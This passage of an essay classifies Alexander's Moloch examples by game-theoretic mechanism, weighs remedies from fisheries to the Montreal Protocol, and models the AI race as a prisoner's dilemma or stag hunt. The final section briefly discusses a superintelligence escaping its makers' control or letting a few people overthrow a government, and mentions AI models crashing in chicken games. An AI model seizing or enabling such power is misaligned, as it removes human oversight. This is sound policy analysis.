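| 5. Low wages | Owners | Deadlock if owners want only profit, otherwise a prisoner's dilemma | Partly | No | Sometimes | Low |
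| 6. Two-income trap | Couples | Contest | For the best schools | No | No | Medium |
| 7. Agriculture | The first farmers, but few later ones | Unclear | In war | Yes | Yes | Medium |
| 8. Arms races | Governments | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or deadlock | Yes | No | Rarely | High for the contest, low for the game |
| 9. Cancer | Nobody | No choice to make | No | No | Yes | High |
| 10. Tax competition | Governments | Prisoner's dilemma, but some small countries gain | Partly | No | Rarely | Medium |
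| 11. Education | Students and employers | Signalling contest, with some real learning | Yes | No | No | Medium |
| 12. Science | Researchers and journals | Stag hunt among journals | For jobs and grants | No | Partly | Medium |
| 13. Corporate subsidies | Officials, firms and voters | Recipients gain, taxpayers lose | In elections | No | Partly | Medium |
| 14. Congress | Members | Prisoner's dilemma if the winners rotate | In elections | No | Partly | Low |

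### Low wages

Whether Alexander's garment maker could afford to pay his workers more depends on his profit margin. Suppose a shirt sells for $5, with $1 going to wages and 25 cents to profit. He can afford a 10% raise, which costs 10 cents a shirt, but a 30% raise would put him out of business unless he can charge more or his workers become more productive.

Of the Indonesian textile, footwear and clothing plants that anti-sweatshop activists targeted in the 1990s, most adjusted to higher wages and some failed. In a 2010 study, the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that wages rose much faster at these plants than at others. Profits fell, but employment did not fall significantly, though smaller plants became more likely to close. The targeted plants supplied brands such as Nike, which had a reputation to protect, so a factory making unbranded shirts might have had less room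 to raise wages.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out that some owners may not want to pay higher wages. If higher wages throughout the industry would raise prices and reduce sales, an owner who cares only about profit prefers that everyone pay low wages. This is a deadlock, as with the two shops that both prefer to open on Sundays.

Managers can also blame competition for their own decisions. In 2003, *The New York Times* and the television programme *Frontline* reported that nine workers had died since 1995 at plants owned by McWane, a pipe maker based in Birmingham, Alabama. The American Cast Iron Pipe Company, a competitor in the same city, had a far better safety record. If a rival could stay in business with safer plants, competition was not forcing pipe makers to run dangerous ones.

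### Agriculture

The essay takes its farming example from Diamond (1999). *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* suggests that farming may have been our "greatest blunder". The evidence that farming was a worse way to get food than foraging is fairly good. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) compared hand-tool farmers with five groups of recent foragers, counting the time needed to process the food and allowing for seed and for grain lost in storage. Farmers got an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, 63% of the foragers' 1,662. Allowing for the risk of a bad harvest and the wait for a crop lowered this to 58% or 59%.

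Most of the likely errors make farming look better. Recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops, while recent foragers often live on land that farmers didn't want. But returns varied a lot among the five forager groups, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The evidence on health is more mixed. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of prehistoric Europeans with what their genes predicted. Early farmers in some parts of Europe were about 1.5 inches (3.8 cm) shorter than predicted, according to Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022). When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the shortfall shrank to 2.8 cm and was no longer statistically significant. Later Europeans grew taller again. According to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals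 interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), body size, diet and infectious disease changed less in many regions than older studies suggested.

Bowles argues that foragers could have reason to take up farming even though it yielded so little for the work, because they only had to compare it with the least rewarding part of foraging. Suppose a family gets 2,000 kilocalories an hour from the best wild foods but spends its last hours gathering seeds that yield 800. It would get more food by spending those last hours planting cereals that yield 1,000. This explains a little farming but not a complete switch, because a family that already farms most of the time gathers only the best wild foods and has no reason to give them up.

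Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, propose that private ownership made farming worthwhile. In a band that shares its food, a lone farmer's neighbours would eat his crop. Owning a field is worthwhile only if most of the group respects ownership, so foraging with sharing and farming with private property can both be equilibria. Crops and herds are also easier to own and defend than scattered wild food. Farming could therefore have benefited settled foragers who already had private stores by reducing conflict, even if it took more work. Bowles and Choi cite data on 870 small-scale societies, of which only 21% got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming. They also note that farming began thousands of years before the first states, so no king is likely to have imposed it.

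They reject the older idea that growing populations forced people to farm, because the first populations to farm seem to have been stable or shrinking. *Spread of the cycles* still treats population growth as one possible trigger, along with scarcer wild food and better crops. It adds that some groups later went back to foraging.

How farming spread is a separate question. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) fitted a simulation to ancient DNA and to the speed at which farming crossed Europe, about a kilometre a year. In the version that fit best, fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any given year, and farming spread mainly because farmers had children and moved.

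Farmers could outnumber foragers without living better. *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers* (2022) attributes their growth to earlier weaning and shorter gaps between births. A farming population that grew by 0.5% a year would be twelve times as large after 500 years, even if no foragers took up farming. Bowles suggests that war also helped, since farmers had grain and animals to defend and enough people to take their neighbours' land. It is unclear how much war contributed.

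Alexander writes that each tribe had to take up farming or die. In Europe, few foragers seem to have taken it up, and farming spread mainly because farming populations grew and replaced them. But this outcome was not inevitable everywhere, since Aboriginal Australians were still foraging on good farmland when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century.

### Tax competition

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of company profit that cannot move. Another 60 units go to whichever country has the lower tax rate, or split evenly if the rates are equal. At 30%, each country collects 39 units in tax. If one cuts its rate to 29%, it collects 46.4 and the other collects 30. If both cut, each collects 37.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 29% each country would again gain by undercutting the other.

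The race has a floor of 18.75%, though. Below that rate, even a country that attracts all the mobile profits collects less than the 30 it could get by charging 30% and letting the mobile firms leave.

A small country may prefer tax competition to an agreement to keep rates high. If it has only 10 in profits that cannot move, it collects 12 when both countries charge 30%. If it cuts its rate to 18%, it attracts all the mobile profits and collects 12.6. Its larger neighbour would collect less by undercutting that rate than by staying at 30%.

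Governments seem to respond to each other's tax cuts. In a 2008 study of 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999, Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano estimated that when other countries cut their headline corporate tax rates by an average of one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. If two countries responded to each other at this rate, a 10-point cut by one would lead to further cuts by both, which would stop once the first had cut its rate by about 20 points in total and the second by about 14.

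But countries can also cut taxes together because the same events or ideas influence all of them. In a 2017 study, Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson examined taxes on capital in 48 American states from 1965 to 2006. After accounting for shared influences and delayed reactions, they found that states tended to change these taxes in the opposite direction to their competitors. American states are not independent countries, but the result is a good reason not to treat parallel tax cuts as proof of a race.

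The OECD reports that the average headline corporate tax rate across more than a hundred jurisdictions fell from 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2021 and has changed little since. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that a general race to the bottom would have turned the whole world into Hong Kong. It cites studies that found no such race in pollution control but some evidence of one in labour regulation.

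In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a German company's subsidiary pays 5% abroad, Germany can collect the missing 10%. The foreign country's low rate then attracts no investment, so it may as well collect the 15% itself. The European Union, Britain and others began applying the tax around the start of 2024.

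The United States did not join the 15% minimum tax. In January 2026, the participating governments agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from the rules that let one country tax profits earned in another. Countries can still apply the minimum to profits that those companies earn within their own borders. But a low-tax country that chooses not to do so can again offer American companies a rate below 15%, which it cannot offer German ones.

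### Education

The competition for degrees that Alexander describes is a signalling contest, like the one among lawyers who work long hours. If every applicant spent another year in education, their ranking would stay the same, and the year would be wasted unless they learned something useful.

In 2006 the Universidad de los Andes, one of Colombia's top universities, cut the coursework for an economics degree by 20% and for a business degree by 14%. If employers valued these degrees only as a signal that a student was able enough to get in, wages should hardly have changed. But Carolina Arteaga found in a 2018 study that wages fell by about 16% for economics graduates and 13% for business graduates. This is strong evidence that employers were paying these graduates for what they had learned, though one university isn't enough to settle the question.

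It also seems doubtful that employers are only waiting for each other to stop asking for degrees. Many American companies have announced that they no longer require them, but in 2024, researchers at Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute estimated that these changes had affected fewer than one in 700 hires. Employers who drop the requirement still need another way to tell applicants apart.

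### Science

Scientific journals are closer to a bad equilibrium that would end if they all switched together. If only one journal requires stricter methods, it loses exciting papers to its rivals, but if all the leading journals require them, authors have no better journal to submit to.

Medical journals made such a switch. In 2004, a group of leading journals announced that they would publish clinical trials only if the researchers had registered them in advance. Registration makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Between May and October 2005, when the rule took effect, the number of trials on the main American registry rose from 13,153 to 22,714. You would expect a quick change like this in a stag hunt once the players trust each other to cooperate.

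But registration doesn't end the competition for jobs. In 2016, Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled laboratories that can publish more by taking less care. In the model, productive laboratories train more students, who later run their own laboratories the same way. Standards fell even though nobody cheated or decided to do worse science. If real laboratories work this way, persuading today's researchers to be careful will not be enough.

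*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* offers a simpler explanation for part of the problem: many scientists did not know their methods were poor. If so, they would need better training rather than a way out of a trap.

### Corporate subsidies and Congress

Alexander estimates that the American government spends around $100 billion a year on subsidies to companies, and says he knows nobody who supports them on principle. But the companies and many of their employees want the money, and some voters like helping farmers. The recipients are getting what they want, so they are not failing to cooperate.

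The taxpayers have a collective action problem. A subsidy of $100 million costs each American about 30 cents, so no taxpayer gains by spending even an afternoon fighting it, while the company that receives it can afford to hire lobbyists. An official who opposes the subsidy may lose donations and then an election, so some selection can occur among officials as well.

A majority in Congress can similarly gain from a wasteful project. *Corporate Welfare and Earmarks*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes such spending, gives an example with five legislators. A project costs taxpayers $50, or $10 in each legislator's district. Three districts get $12 each in benefits and two get $2 each. The project passes by three votes to two, although the benefits total only $40.

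Whether this is a trap depends on who wins later votes. Suppose there are five such projects and the majority changes, so that each area wins three times and loses twice. Each area gains $2 when it wins and loses $8 when it loses, so it loses $10 overall. All five areas would be better off with a rule against these projects, but each legislator still has a reason to vote for the ones that help at home. If the same three areas win every time, they gain $10 each and the other two lose $40 each, so the winners have no reason to accept the rule.

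Alexander's evidence about Congress is that only 9% of Americans liked it, while 62% of those who knew who their own representative was approved of that person. Figures like these could arise without a trap. If half the districts want higher taxes and half want lower ones, each district can elect a member it likes and still dislike Congress, because half the other members want the opposite. The districts couldn't fix this by all agreeing to vote differently, since no result would please both halves.

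### How many examples fit each mechanism

Sorted by the mechanism that seems to matter most, the list looks like this:

- Collective action failure (four): the prisoner's dilemma, fish farms, tax competition and science.
- Contests (four): the dollar auction, the two-income trap, arms races and education.
- Selection, with or without population growth (three): rats, agriculture and cancer.
- Conflicts in which some parties prefer the result (three): low wages, corporate subsidies and Congress.

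Some of these examples could belong in a different category. Low wages would fall under selection if generous firms in the industry usually fail, and Congress would be a collective action failure if the winners change from vote to vote. An arms race is not a trap if the governments would want the weapons whatever their rivals did.

Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* sorts most of the list into only two groups, prisoner's dilemmas and races to the bottom. It puts nine examples in the second group, including Malthusian traps, arms races and science. This follows Alexander's wording, but it groups rats with governments, even though only governments can choose. Population growth matters in only two of the fourteen examples, the rats and agriculture, although Alexander describes the first ten as Malthusian.

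Only the rats, agriculture and cancer clearly fit all of the essay's summary, in which those who refuse to sacrifice a value die out and the rest end up worse off without gaining any advantage over each other. Agriculture fits only where farmers replaced foragers and lived worse than the foragers had.

Seven more examples fit, at least as Alexander describes them, if we drop the requirement that those who refuse die out: fish farms, low wages, the two-income trap, arms races, tax competition, education and science. The other four still don't fit. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* asks what other value anyone gives up in a prisoner's dilemma or a dollar auction, and there doesn't seem to be one. Corporate subsidies and Congress don't fit because some competitors can come out ahead.

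## Matching the remedy to the mechanism

A remedy has to change whatever produces the bad result, which may be the payoffs, the parties' doubts about each other, population growth or the rules that determine who survives.

### Prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, the remedy has to remove the gain from defecting. An owner on Alexander's lake gains $299 a month by switching off a filter, so the expected fine must be higher than that. The better the monitoring, the smaller the fine can be. A $400 fine is enough only if the inspector catches at least three offenders in four. If he catches one in ten, the fine must exceed $2,990, about three times the most any farm can earn in a month.

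A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which began to charge parents about $3 for collecting a child late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could buy. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

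The penalties don't have to come from a government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their own users managed. She proposed eight design principles that the long-lasting ones shared:

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to what each user contributes.
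3. A say for most users in changing the rules.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities that respect the users' right to make rules.
8. In larger systems, small organizations nested inside bigger ones.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases. Some of the results were:

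| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Nested organizations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Whom the monitors answer to seems to matter more than whether there are any. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with paid guards. Villagers hired and supervised the guards in one forest, while local authorities paid them in the other, where people were beginning to take too much wood.

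These are correlations, and in some of them cause and effect could be reversed. In a study of 95 village forests in India, guards were more common where the forest was in poor condition, probably because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Many cases had no information on some of the principles, so each row of the table covers a different set of cases. Critics add that formal penalties may be unnecessary where people already trust each other, and that fixed boundaries don't suit herders who negotiate access from season to season.

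### The dispute over fishing quotas

Governments have often tried to save a fishery by limiting the total catch. This protects the fish if the limit is low enough and boats obey it, but crews still race to catch as much as they can before the season closes. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a share of the total catch, and the season grew to about eight months. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, compares 39 American fisheries that adopted such shares with similar ones that did not. The shares slowed the race on average, but the season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species that boats catch along with others.

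Shares that owners can sell may also give them a reason to protect the fish, since a share is worth more when the stock is healthy. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, tested this with records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable quotas. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its previous maximum. By 2003, about 27% of the fisheries had collapsed, but the rate was about half that among those with tradable quotas. They estimated that only 9% would have collapsed if every fishery had switched to tradable quotas in 1970.

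However, governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for quotas. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching similar fisheries, but Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, objected that matching did not rule out reverse causation. They found that fisheries with and without quotas had already been on different paths. After adjusting for this, they still estimated that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by around 7% to 8%. The benefit took about ten years to appear and was larger where owners could trade their quotas, the law protected property well and the fish bred quickly. A small catch also doesn't always mean that there are few fish, and in the small sample with direct estimates of fish stocks, the effect was not statistically significant.

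So quotas probably reduce collapses, but they can have serious side effects. Young, Webster and colleagues (2018), in *Moving Beyond Panaceas in Fisheries Governance*, list places where quotas shut out indigenous fishers or ended up in a few hands, and fisheries where stocks declined anyway. Powerful quota owners have also lobbied for catch limits above what scientists recommended. The economist Daniel Bromley complained in *Abdicating Responsibility* (2009) that governments were giving the industry a permanent source of wealth for free. Harte, Larkin and colleagues (2009), in *IFQs and responsible fisheries policy*, replied that he had overgeneralized and offered no empirical evidence against a tool that worked. Bromley's complaint is mainly about who gets the money, and a government could address it by auctioning the quotas.

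### Stag hunt

Players in a stag hunt need assurance more than punishment. If a stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone yields nothing, a hunter needs to be 75% sure that his partner will stay for the stag. If he can see his partner leave in time to catch a late hare worth 2, he needs to be only 50% sure.

Inspections do the same for governments. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile.

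A pledge that binds only if enough others sign can also provide assurance. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. The table shows one resident's payoff under different rules. The payment of 5 in the last row is illustrative.

| Rule | Helps, others refuse | Refuses, others refuse | Helps, others help | Refuses, others help |
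|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 900 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| As above, plus 5 for those who agreed if it fails | 5 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The first rule removes the risk of wasted effort, but people can still leave the work to others. Requiring everyone to agree removes that temptation. A resident who expects somebody to refuse still has no reason to walk to the town hall, though. Paying him if somebody does refuse gives him one, so agreeing is now better whatever the others do. Tabarrok calls this a dominant assurance contract. If everyone agrees, the organizer pays nothing. In the version described in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a signer either pays $80 for something worth $100 to him or collects a bonus.

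An organizer on the lake could ask every owner to sign a filter pact and promise that, if anyone refuses, he will pay $5 to each owner who signed. This would cost him at most $4,995. But an owner who had signed could still gain by secretly switching off his filter, so someone would have to inspect the filters.

The contract works much less well when the organizer doesn't know how much people value the project. Suppose their values are spread evenly between $0 and $1. According to *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, the most an organizer can expect to raise grows only with the square root of the number of people. The post's formula gives about $2 from 100 people and $20 from 10,000, although the project is worth about $5,000 to the larger group. In a large group, hardly anyone's signature decides the result, so people have less reason to sign. Tabarrok had written that the profit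 grows in proportion to the number of people, which the post attributes to a mathematical error.

Refund bonuses helped small groups in the laboratory. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten people two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for projects that were always worth more than that to the group. Without bonuses, 43.5% of projects reached the target. A 20% bonus on each contribution, paid if the project failed, raised this to 60.5%. A bonus only for contributions in the first minute raised it to 67.0%, which still left a third of the projects unfunded. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that offering a bonus also signals a project's quality to investors, because an entrepreneur with a strong project is less likely to have to pay it.

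### Chicken

Players in chicken need to settle who gives way. Reassurance can backfire, as it did when messages led AI models to crash more often. A player can settle it by committing to go straight. In an example made famous by the strategist Herman Kahn, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. With the payoffs used earlier, the other driver then swerves and gets 1 instead of the 0 from crashing. If both drivers throw out their wheels, they crash.

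Taking turns is safer and gives each driver an average of 2.5, compared with 2 when both choose at random. A mediator can do slightly better by choosing with equal probability between "both swerve", "only the first swerves" and "only the second swerves", and telling each driver only his own part. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so he obeys. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so he expects 2 whether he obeys or not and has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages 2.67, and they never crash.

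Ostrom describes a group of about a hundred fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, who fought for years over the best places to put their nets and then began taking turns. Every September they drew lots for named fishing spots. Each boat then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day until May. Anyone who took another boat's spot had to deal with its crew, so the fishermen needed hardly any other monitoring.

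### Positional competition

In a contest over rank, a cap or tax has to reduce everyone's effort together. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of ice hockey helmets in a 1973 essay. A player without a helmet might see a little better than his opponents, but if nobody wore one, nobody had the advantage and more players got hurt. Many players who would not wear a helmet alone therefore favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, when about 70% of players already wore them. This suggests that the advantage of going without was small, or that players had mostly been afraid of looking timid.

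A tax leaves people free to compete but makes competing more expensive. Suppose two players are each spending 25 in a Tullock contest for a prize of 100, and the government taxes their spending at 100%. Each now spends 12.5 on effort and pays 12.5 in tax. Their chances of winning don't change, and half the money they would have wasted goes to the government. Robert Frank proposes to tax families on what they earn minus what they save, at rates that rise with their spending. Families would then buy smaller houses but keep their places relative to each other. But the tax would also discourage spending that has nothing to do with rank. India and Sri Lanka introduced taxes on personal spending in the late 1950s but soon dropped them, so there is little evidence of how well Frank's version would work.

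Giving every contestant more money doesn't help. In the school-district example, a housing grant for all the families would push up prices just as the income from their second jobs did.

A cap also fails if people can compete in another way. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed a 5:5:3 ratio for battleships, but it limited cruisers only to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, not in number. The navies soon began to build cruisers right up to those limits. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on how many each navy could have, but another in 1930 allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The treaty probably did save money on battleships for over a decade, but each limit lasted only while Japan was willing to accept a lower rank.

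### Malthusian growth

In a Malthusian trap, only a limit on births or migration can keep income up without raising the death rate. The US National Park Service has limited births among the wild horses at the Maryland end of Assateague Island, where staff began darting mares with a contraceptive in 1994. The herd grew from 28 horses in 1968 to about 175 in 2001 and later fell below 100. The decline was slow partly because mares that had fewer foals lived longer.

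Governments can do great harm by limiting how many children people have, and may not need to. China's fertility rate fell from almost 6 children per woman in 1970 to under 3 in 1979, before the one-child policy began, though officials were already pressing couples to marry late and have fewer children.

A voluntary limit on family size may not last, because people who ignore it have more children. Suppose 95% of couples have two children, 5% have three, and all children grow up to have as many as their parents did. After eight generations, the descendants of the larger families outnumber the rest. Real children often don't copy their parents, so the limit could last much longer.

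### Selection

An agreement among the firms in a market fails if firms that haven't joined it grow faster. Suppose the existing firms all agree to pay decent wages, and a newcomer that pays less enters with 1% of the market. If it grows by 10% a year and the others by 5%, it takes about a century to reach half the market. If it triples in size relative to them each year, it takes about four years. To prevent this, rules have to stop the newcomer from entering or from growing faster than the others.

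A weak correction can leave many defectors. In the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, defectors average 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, where x is the share of cooperators. If a keeper gives each cooperator enough food for 1.5 more offspring, cooperators spread only until they make up half the population. They take over completely only if the extra food supports at least 2 more offspring each.

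Clothing brands changed which factories could survive in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. More than 200 brands signed a binding agreement to have independent engineers inspect their suppliers and to drop any that refused to make repairs. The agreement covered about 1,600 factories, and the signatories stopped buying from more than a hundred of them. A factory could no longer win these customers by neglecting safety, though it could still sell to brands that hadn't signed.

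The same approach can work where nobody chooses. Some cotton plants produce a toxin that kills caterpillars, which favours any caterpillars that can resist it. American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton nearby, where vulnerable insects could survive and mate with the resistant ones. The pink bollworm remained vulnerable in Arizona for more than a decade, but it became resistant within about eight years in India, where few farmers planted these refuges. Refuges slow selection among the insects, but each farmer would rather leave planting them to his neighbours, so the remedy also requires rules for farmers.

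### How the Montreal Protocol changed the game

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also bans trade in those chemicals with countries that don't join, and members agreed to restrict some products containing them. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade measures turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries want to join if enough others do.

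A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each can pay 10 to give up the chemicals, which benefits every country, itself included, by 1. If all of them do so, each gains 90, but any one country would save 9 by staying out. Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each broken trading link costs both sides 0.3. If m other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.3m in trade, while one that joins pays the net cost of 9 and loses 0.3 × (99 − m) in trade. Joining is better only if m is at least 65, so the countries are in a stag hunt with a hundred players.

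The treaty also reduced the risk of joining too early. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, which together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

Trade measures were not the only reason for this success. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that even if the United States acted alone, controls would cost it $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By that estimate, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Industry was also developing substitutes, and China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change.

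The treaty did not end cheating either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Scientists could detect the cheating by measuring the atmosphere, an advantage many other agreements lack.

### A single ruler over everything

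Alexander's Gardener could in principle apply all of these remedies. It could fine polluters, tell drivers who should swerve, cap contests, limit births and keep ruthless firms out of a market. Unlike a national government, it wouldn't have to worry about foreign competitors undercutting its rules, because it would govern everyone.

But most of these remedies need much less power. The lake needs an inspector who can collect fines, and Alanya's fishermen needed only a lottery and a calendar. Ostrom's cases are also evidence that users can often make their own rules, and that outsiders may make bad ones. In Nepal, a town government banned people from taking anything from a forest, including the leaves and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. Few people complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure.

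A single ruler also doesn't end competition among the people below. In 1958, Chinese officials competing for Mao Zedong's approval inflated their harvest reports so much that the government announced 375 million tons of grain. The true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from villages based on these reports, and most estimates put the deaths in the famine that followed at between 15 and 45 million. A superintelligent ruler might be harder to deceive, but only if its own parts didn't compete in the same way.

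The greatest risk is that nobody could remove a bad ruler. Suppose a good government has a 1% chance each year of turning bad. If people can replace a bad government after ten years on average, they live under one about 9% of the time in the long run. If they can never replace it, they have a 63% chance of living under one after a century. A machine ruler's values might not drift like this, but then any mistake in its original values would be permanent. Rivals would also have a very strong reason to compete to become the ruler, so the remedy could start the most destructive contest of all.

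### Mismatched remedies and their signs

| Mechanism | Mismatched remedy | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Reassurance without penalties | Parties defect even when they know that the others are cooperating |
| Stag hunt | Heavy penalties without information about the others | Parties cooperate as soon as they can see each other, before anyone pays a fine |
| Chicken | Assurance that the other side will give way | Both sides become bolder after talks, and there are more crashes |
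| Deadlock | An agreement to cooperate | Both sides refuse even a deal that they could verify |
| Positional competition | A cap on one kind of effort | Spending moves to whatever the cap leaves out |
| Positional competition | More money for every contestant | The same people win and the price rises |
| Malthusian growth | Higher output alone | Population rises until income per head is back where it was |
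| Selection | Promises from the present actors | Those who keep their promises shrink or disappear |
| Conflict of interest | An appeal to the common good | The parties that benefit from the present system block every reform |

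## Working out which game the AI race is

AI companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The American and Chinese governments are competing too. Many of the people running this race say it could end in disaster. How they rank the outcomes determines whether they need penalties or reassurance to slow down, or don't want to slow down at all. Here pausing counts as cooperation and racing as defection.

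### Three views of the race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that an international safety treaty was fanciful. A country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but first set out its payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. Aschenbrenner's argument is less clearly a prisoner's dilemma, because fear that the other side will cheat could also start a race in a stag hunt, where neither side is tempted to cheat.

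*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes another argument for racing, from Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a country with nuclear weapons can promise to hold back and still retaliate if attacked, but a country that has kept a promise not to build superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a prisoner's dilemma only when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the loss from the extra danger. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country at the normal pace has a chance x of beating a rival that accelerates, so accelerating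 alone brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and in a stag hunt if c is 20. Both accelerating is an equilibrium in either case, because once one country has accelerated, the other loses c whatever it does and improves its chance of winning by accelerating too.

A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, all of which make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten everyone.

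Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack the data centres first. A machine able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. On this view, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

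Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both countries hold back and 1 each if both race. They also give 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to its rival, but these two numbers seem to have been swapped by mistake, since they would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. With the numbers switched, the game is a stag hunt, and holding back has the higher expected payoff if a country thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back too.

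The AI race may be a deadlock for people who expect large gains and little danger. If AGI would soon cure diseases and make everyone richer, and the chance of disaster is tiny, both sides are better off racing than pausing. People who think the danger is larger may still want to stop them from racing.

### The crossover from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

These views can all come from the same model with different numbers. In the LessWrong post's version, winning the race is worth W and losing it costs W. Whoever builds superintelligence first has a chance p of losing control of it, which costs each side d. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out. The expected payoffs are:

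- both pause: 0
- build alone: (1 − p)W − pd
- both build: −pd
- pause alone: −(1 − p)W − pd

If the other side is pausing, you gain by building only if (1 − p)W is greater than pd. Pausing together is therefore an equilibrium once

p > W / (W + d)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. The table uses W = 10 and d = 90. Its last column shows how sure you must be that the other side will pause for pausing to be your better choice.

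| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Pause alone | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
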